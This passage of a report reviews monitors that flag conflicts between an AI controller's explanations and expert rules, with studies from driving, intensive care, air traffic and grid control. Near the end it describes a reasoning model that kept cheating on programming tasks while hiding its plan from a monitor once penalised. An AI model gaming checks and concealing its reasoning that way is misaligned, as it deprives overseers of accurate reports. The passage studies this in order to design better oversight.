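Waiting for a second flag can remove many false alarms. With Qwen3.5-4B, requiring two consecutive flags raised the precision of detecting inconsistency from 58 to 88 percent, but lowered recall from 88 to 60 percent. If the model ran in real time, waiting for the second flag would add only a tenth of a second. The researchers worked with recorded plans, so they don't know whether acting on the flags would make driving safer.

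### Unusual explanations as a warning

Some monitors look for explanations that are unusual for the model, whether or not they break an expert rule. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) does this for a network that steers a simulated car. For each camera image, it computes how much a small change in each pixel would change the steering. It reduces this "attention map" to one number and gives a warning if that number is abnormal compared with those from normal driving. In tests with more than 350 failures caused by bad weather, poor light or deliberately faulty networks, ThirdEye warned of up to 98 percent of them, up to three seconds ahead.

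The number is of little use for judging whether the network had good reasons. One version averages the change in the map from one image to the next. As the formula is written, increases and decreases cancel, so attention could move from the lane markings to the sky without changing the average. A conflict detector with the rule "the lane markings should matter" would need the information about where attention falls, which this average discards.

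In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested that version on 265 failures from the same line of work and compared it with SelfOracle and with ensembles. An ensemble is a set of steering networks trained from different random starting points, and it gives a warning when the networks disagree about how to steer.

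| Monitor | Precision, all failures | Recall, all failures | Precision, faulty networks only | Recall, faulty networks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 43% | 95% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 65% | 57% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 100% | 92% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 98% | 93% |

About three in four of ThirdEye's warnings were false. Grewal and colleagues summarise precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a score that gives recall much more weight:

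$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}$$

ThirdEye's average score was still 66 percent. By this formula, the coolant detector with 7.5 percent precision and 80 percent recall would score 41 percent, although 12 of every 13 of its flags are false.

The results for faulty networks are the most relevant to conflict detection because the weather was normal and the fault was inside the network. ThirdEye caught far more of these failures than SelfOracle, which uses only the images, so the explanations did contain a warning of failure. But even an ensemble of only five networks gave a similar warning without false alarms, and ThirdEye took about 100 times as long as an ensemble to process an image.

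Ensembles may not replace a check on reasons, however. Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that drove well, so their ensembles may have reacted to the view from a car that was already leaving its lane. Such a reaction would not warn of a bad reason while the car was still driving properly.

The size of an explanation can also help show whether a model's answer is wrong. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) explain an image classifier's answer by finding a minimal set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantees the answer even if all the other pixels change slightly. For one network that reads handwritten digits, this set averaged 177 pixels when the answer was right and 399 when it was wrong. A large set means the answer depends on many details, so small changes in many places could overturn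 it.

Wu and colleagues also gave a digit-reading network photographs of objects and traffic signs. A randomly chosen traffic sign had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit 98 percent of the time, and a randomly chosen object did 93 percent of the time. Explanation size separated the unfamiliar images from the digits better than the network's confidence did.

Detecting wrong answers was harder. A classifier that used both size and confidence was 82 percent accurate on digits, in a sample where half the answers were wrong. But one of the digit networks was wrong only about 6 percent of the time. If the classifier were equally accurate on right and wrong answers, fewer than a quarter of its flags for such a network would be correct. Even the fastest settings took an average of 28 to 42 seconds to explain a digit, which is too slow for most controllers.

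A monitor can also compare many explanations at once. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) defines "explanation shift" as a statistical difference between a model's explanations on its training data and on new data. In a related test of whether a model treats social groups alike, the thesis trains a classifier to tell two sets of attributions apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the test has found no difference between the two sets.

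Mougan Navarro reports that explanation shift is a more sensitive sign of changes in a model's behaviour than shifts in the data alone. It can also avoid false alarms from inputs the model doesn't use. For example, if a humidity sensor drifts but the coolant controller doesn't use it, the interventional attributions stay the same. However, the comparison requires a batch of proposals, so it can't be used to decide whether to stop a single one. It would also show no shift if the controller had relied on the clock since training.

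*Drive the Thoughts* reports that Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of an earlier Alpamayo model and found that its trajectories deviated 5.3 times more when its written reasoning changed. This suggests that a change in reasoning can reveal that a disturbance has affected the model, but a trajectory that deviates further isn't necessarily less safe.

### The missing experiment

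Separate tests of an action check and a conflict detector can't show how many more unsafe proposals a plant would catch by adding the detector to its existing check. Suppose the check catches 90 of 100 unsafe proposals and the detector catches 80. Together they would catch 90 if the detector found only proposals that the check already stops, and all 100 if it also found the 10 that the check misses. If their misses were independent, they would catch 98. At the earlier false alarm rate, the detector could raise up to 990 false alarms, or about 124 for each of the eight additional catches.

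*Drive the Thoughts* has safety labels but does not check the planned path or test a combined monitor. Ayoub and colleagues' study of optical networks did not include an action check, and neither did T-FIX, which found no consistent link between expert reasons and accuracy.

A better experiment would run the action check, the conflict detector and the combination on the same large set of proposals from one controller. It would simulate the consequences of each action to determine which proposals were unsafe, because labels based on the action check's own limits would make that check perfect by definition. Each arrangement should raise the same number of flags, since the combination could otherwise do better simply by flagging more. The comparison should also include an ensemble, which may provide the same warning without any expert rules.

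About 100 unsafe proposals would be enough for a useful estimate of recall. With that many, a measured recall of 80 percent would be compatible with a true value between about 71 and 87 percent. If only 1 percent of proposals are unsafe, finding 100 unsafe ones would require around 10,000 proposals. Researchers could save time by simulating dangerous situations more often than they normally occur, provided they corrected the measured precision for the true rate of unsafe proposals.

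Testing the detector on controllers that act safely for bad reasons requires a second stage. The researchers could run several sound controllers, and several copies that follow the clock instead of the temperature, while the time of day still predicts the temperature. They would record which controllers the detector flags, then heat the reactor at unusual hours and see which ones fail. If the flagged controllers are the ones that fail, the flags were useful warnings even though every action was safe at the time. The people who write the expert rules should not know which faults the researchers have planted, because a rule written for a known fault will almost certainly find it.

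## What happens after a conflict is flagged

If about 7.5 percent of flags mark an unsafe proposal, as in the earlier example, a plant that blocks every flagged proposal will mostly block safe ones. It has other options:

| Response | What happens to the proposal | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Log | It goes ahead, and engineers review it later | The action looks safe and only the reason is odd |
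| Warn | It goes ahead unless the operator steps in | The operator has time to undo the action before it does harm |
| Ask for confirmation | It waits for a person | Waiting is safe |
| Substitute a safe default | A tested action replaces it | There is no time to ask, and doing nothing is dangerous |
| Block | The current setting stays | Doing nothing is safe |

Blocking a bad proposal for an overheating reactor leaves the coolant flow unchanged, so the reactor keeps getting hotter. Switching to a safe default, such as maximum cooling, would be better. A drug dose can often wait a few minutes for a doctor to review it, but emergency control of a power grid leaves no time for human review.

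The response to a flag should depend on the proposed action as well as the reason for it. If the controller proposes raising the coolant flow in a hot reactor because it is 3 p.m., blocking the proposal would withhold coolant the reactor needs. The monitor should let this action through and log the flag for the engineers.

### The blocking rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged proposal is unsafe, $H$ the harm that blocking an unsafe proposal avoids, and $C$ the cost of blocking a safe one. Letting the proposal through costs $pH$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-p)C$. Blocking is therefore better when

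$$pH > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{H}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At $p$ = 7.5 percent, blocking makes sense only if the harm it avoids is more than about 12 times the cost of a needless block. If a needless block loses €20,000 of production, that harm must be more than about €247,000.

$H$ is the harm avoided, so it is smaller if the reactor would suffer some damage even after a block. $C$ includes any accidents that a needless stop causes.

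Few plants will know $p$ precisely, but a rough range may be enough. If $p$ is between 2 and 20 percent, the required ratio is between 49 and 4. Anywhere in that range, a plant should block if the harm is 100 times the cost, but not if the harm is only twice the cost.

$p$ also varies between kinds of conflict. If half of the flags for "high temperature lowers the flow" mark an unsafe action, blocking those actions is worthwhile once the harm from an unsafe action exceeds the loss from blocking a safe one. If only 1 percent of the flags about the clock mark an unsafe action, the harm must be more than 99 times the loss. Finding the cause of a flag also changes $p$, since a flag caused by a faulty explanation is weak evidence that the action is unsafe.

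### Asking a doctor

The blocking rule compares only two responses. Whether it is better to ask a person depends on how well people recognise unsafe proposals.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, played by a mannequin, and prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses that the researchers had invented but presented as an AI system's advice. For two patients, the advice was an extreme overdose or underdose. The doctors said whether they would stop the doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

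The doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. Including requests for a senior opinion raises the unsafe figure to 92 percent. In half of the unsafe cases, a researcher playing the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted unsafe recommendations they had meant to stop.

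Suppose a detector sent its 1,070 flags, 80 correct and 990 false, to people who performed like these doctors. Let each unsafe action cost 10 units and each needless stop 1 unit:

| Response to all 1,070 flags | Unsafe proposals carried out | Safe proposals stopped | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | 80 | 0 | 800 |
| Block everything | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| Ask a person | About 14 | About 287 | About 420 |

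Asking is the best of the three if a review costs less than about 0.35 units. The estimate is probably optimistic. It assumes that people and the detector err independently, but both may miss the same subtle faults. The doctors were also under no time pressure, and the extreme doses may have been easier to recognise than most real errors.

### Whether explanations help

The screen also gave four kinds of explanation, including the five inputs that supposedly mattered most. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. They rested on an individual explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the study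 had too few doctors to tell whether that difference was real.

The doctors rated the explanations as useful (3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), but their rating of each kind of explanation did not correlate with how much they looked at it. They also did not look back at the patient's chart and monitor more often after unsafe advice. They had chosen their own doses before seeing the screen, so they may have rejected the advice because it was far from their own answer, which would amount to an action check. An operator who has not worked out an answer first could do worse.

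Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of explanations more directly in a randomised experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. Hospital clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease in written cases with chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, and these lowered the clinicians' accuracy from a baseline of 73 percent by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not rule out a modest benefit from explanations but gives no good evidence of one.

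University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A conflict detector with a rule against using bone density to diagnose pneumonia could have flagged this, but many clinicians apparently did not check the explanations against their own medical knowledge.

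Explanations may also add little when the advice is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a map of the image regions behind it. The last increase was not statistically significant.

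### Explanations that match what experts know

Even an expert who studies the explanation may check the wrong thing. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), Han, Ektefaie and colleagues showed made-up explanations of image classifiers to 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. Each explanation highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image and came with a very high or very low score for how faithfully it described the model. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend).

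For chest X-rays, highlighting the relevant area raised the doctors' rating by 1.81 points when the explanation was faithful and by 1.11 points when it was not. Both effects were statistically significant. Faithfulness raised the rating by 0.82 points when the highlighted area was relevant and by 0.11 when it was irrelevant, but neither effect was significant. The doctors therefore tended to trust a model because its explanation looked medically sensible, even when, according to the faithfulness score, the explanation didn't describe the model.

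Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople rely on faithfulness instead, but the evidence for this is weaker. None of the differences was significant for students, who were the laypeople in the chest X-ray task, and only one of the four comparisons was significant for doctors, who were the laypeople in a task about butterflies.

A monitor should test whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning before showing it to an expert. If the explanation fails, the monitor should withhold it or clearly label it unreliable, since a faithfulness score next to a plausible image may not be enough to warn the expert.

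### Air traffic controllers

Studies of air traffic controllers mostly measure how people experience explanations, not whether they catch errors. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), Hurter, Degas and colleagues gave 21 experienced and student controllers a program's solutions for keeping aircraft apart. The program showed the solution alone, with a heat map of safe and unsafe routes, or as a storyboard with alternatives.

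| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Solution alone | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases: the solution was easy to understand | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Easy cases: I understand why the program proposed it | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| Hard cases: the solution was easy to understand | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Hard cases: I understand why the program proposed it | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The extra information made the solution seem harder to understand, without making the reason for it any clearer.

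Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, report a more favourable result from the same project. Heat maps lowered mental workload, measured from brain activity, and made controllers more willing to use the tool, but did not significantly change how they thought it would affect their performance. In the ratings from Hurter and colleagues, however, average agreement with "I would like to use this tool in the future" was lower for the heat map (2.23) than for the solution alone (3.22). Nearly all the averages in those ratings are multiples of one ninth, so they don't seem to cover all 21 participants, which may explain the contradiction. Neither paper describes a test with deliberately bad advice, so a lower workload could mean either that controllers understood the solution faster or that they examined it less.

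For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor. They were less likely to want one when they already agreed with the advice. Skipping the explanation saves time, but an operator who agrees with raising the flow at 3 p.m. will not find out that the model based its advice on the time of day.

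### Naming the conflict

A detector could show the operator a short message instead of an attribution chart: "High reactor temperature lowered the proposed flow. Under the plant rule, it should raise the flow." None of the experiments above tested whether such a message works better than a raw explanation.

There are reasons to expect that it would. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had to notice that the highlighted area was bone and then realise that bone density was irrelevant. Naming the conflict would do both steps for them. It would also put the problem in terms operators work with. Fennedy and colleagues describe an earlier project in which controllers saw charts, made with SHAP and two similar tools, of the inputs behind predicted take-off delays. They objected that the charts did not show why the chosen inputs mattered operationally.

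A clear message can still be wrong. When most flags are false, operators may start to dismiss them all, or they may follow the detector as uncritically as some clinicians followed the biased model. If the message names the rule, an engineer can at least object that the rule doesn't apply that day.

A trial could adapt the design of *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, which randomly assigned physicians to work without advice or with one of three formats of language-model output. The groups would receive the proposal alone or with an attribution chart, a named conflict, or a plain "please check this". The last group is necessary because any interruption might make people more careful. The trial should include false flags at a realistic rate and measure both how many safe proposals people reject and how many unsafe ones they catch.

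A conflict could also be one piece of evidence among several. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool used in a grid control room. It shows evidence for and against a range of options instead of giving a single recommendation to accept or reject. An operator who sees a conflict listed against one option then has others to choose from.

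### A grid assistant with an attention budget

Operators can respond to only a limited number of messages, however good the messages are. Marot, Donnot and colleagues included this limit in a competition for programs that run a simulated power grid (*Learning to run a power network with trust*, 2022). The programs had to keep the grid working through line failures and warn the operator when they predicted they would fail.

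Each program had an attention budget of at most 3 points. An alarm cost 1 point, and the budget recovered at 1.5 points per day. The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a blackout, which would give an operator time to study the problem. An alarm in the last 10 minutes was too late to count, and one more than an hour ahead was too vague. For a program that failed after a valid alarm, the score was

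$$100\left(1 - \frac{|35 - m|}{25}\right) \times F$$

where $m$ is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout, and $F$ is 1 if the alarm named the right area of the grid and 0.67 if not. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200, and avoiding a blackout altogether scored 100.

The winning program got through 16 of 24 simulated weeks without a blackout, and gave a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 failures. It raised about 0.63 alarms per day, or about 83 over the roughly 132 days it kept the grid running. Most of these cannot have come shortly before a blackout, but some may still have been reasonable, because the program could have prevented a blackout after raising them.

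The researchers also found that whether an alarm is useful depends on what the controller can do. They tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. It worked in 14 of 24 scenarios with a controller that did nothing, but in only 10 with one that could fix some overloads. The second controller often dealt with the problem itself, so the rule used up the budget on needless alarms. When the researchers added simulated line failures to the rule, successes rose to 21 with the first controller and 13 with the second.

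These alarms predict failure rather than compare reasons, but a conflict detector would face the same limit. If a controller made a proposal every five minutes, the detector that flags 1,070 of every 10,000 proposals would raise about 31 flags a day. The competition's budget allows 1.5. To stay within it, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.5 percent of proposals and log the rest. Marot and colleagues chose the budget to model human attention but did not measure it on operators, so a real control room would have to find its own limit.

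### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

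High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and many AI-based medical devices. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

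Article 14 does not require a conflict detector or any particular kind of explanation. A detector could help people notice anomalies, but a plant that only logs the detector's flags would still need a way to override the controller. In emergency grid control, oversight must largely consist of setting limits beforehand and being able to switch to a safe mode. The experiments with doctors show that a person with full authority to stop a system will sometimes let unsafe advice through.

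### Training on the flags

Engineers who find a conflict will want to correct the model, and the flags seem to offer a convenient way to do it. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations Are Useful*, train a network to make accurate predictions and have acceptable explanations at the same time:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{explanation error}$$

The explanation error grows when the network's attributions disagree with what experts specify, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this error. One test used photographs of skin. About half the images of harmless marks contained coloured patches, and none of the images of cancer did, so a network could learn that a patch means no cancer. Penalising attribution to the patches made the network better at classifying images without them.

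This shows that the method can correct a real fault, but the case was favourable because experts could mark exactly where the patches were. In a plant, several inputs may carry the same information. Suppose electricity is always cheapest at 3 p.m., when solar power is plentiful. A controller that is penalised for using the time of day to decide when to raise the flow can avoid the penalty by using the price instead. Its proposals on the training data stay the same, and the engineers' rules allow it to raise the flow when the price is low, so the flags disappear. But the reactor still overheats if it gets hot at 3 a.m.

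This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reduces the penalty by whatever change is easiest, and hiding a fault can be easier than removing it. Something similar happened with written reasons when Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, penalised a language model for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With strong enough training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the plan.

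Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 controllers are faulty and the detector flags 80 of them. Engineers retrain those 80 until none is flagged, which corrects 60 and trains the other 20 to pass while still faulty. Only 40 faulty controllers remain, so the plants are safer than before. But the detector now flags none of them, and anyone who treats the absence of a flag as evidence of safety will be wrong about all 40.

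Expert approval can create the same pressure. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want assistants to learn from operators' feedback, and Fennedy and colleagues suggest that a system could learn from controllers' reasons for accepting or rejecting advice. Such feedback could teach a model useful things its designers missed. But if experts reward explanations that match their knowledge, as the doctors judging X-rays did, a model can earn approval by producing explanations they agree with.

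A safer way to use a flag is to find the fault and then change the model's inputs or training data. Engineers could remove the clock from the controller's inputs, or add simulations in which the reactor gets hot at every hour and at every electricity price. A controller that follows the clock or the price would then perform badly in training, whatever its attributions look like. To check the result, engineers should keep some tests out of training, including a second detector that uses a different explanation method and a set of test cases with hot reactors at unusual hours. If they keep retraining the controller until it passes those tests, they will need new ones.
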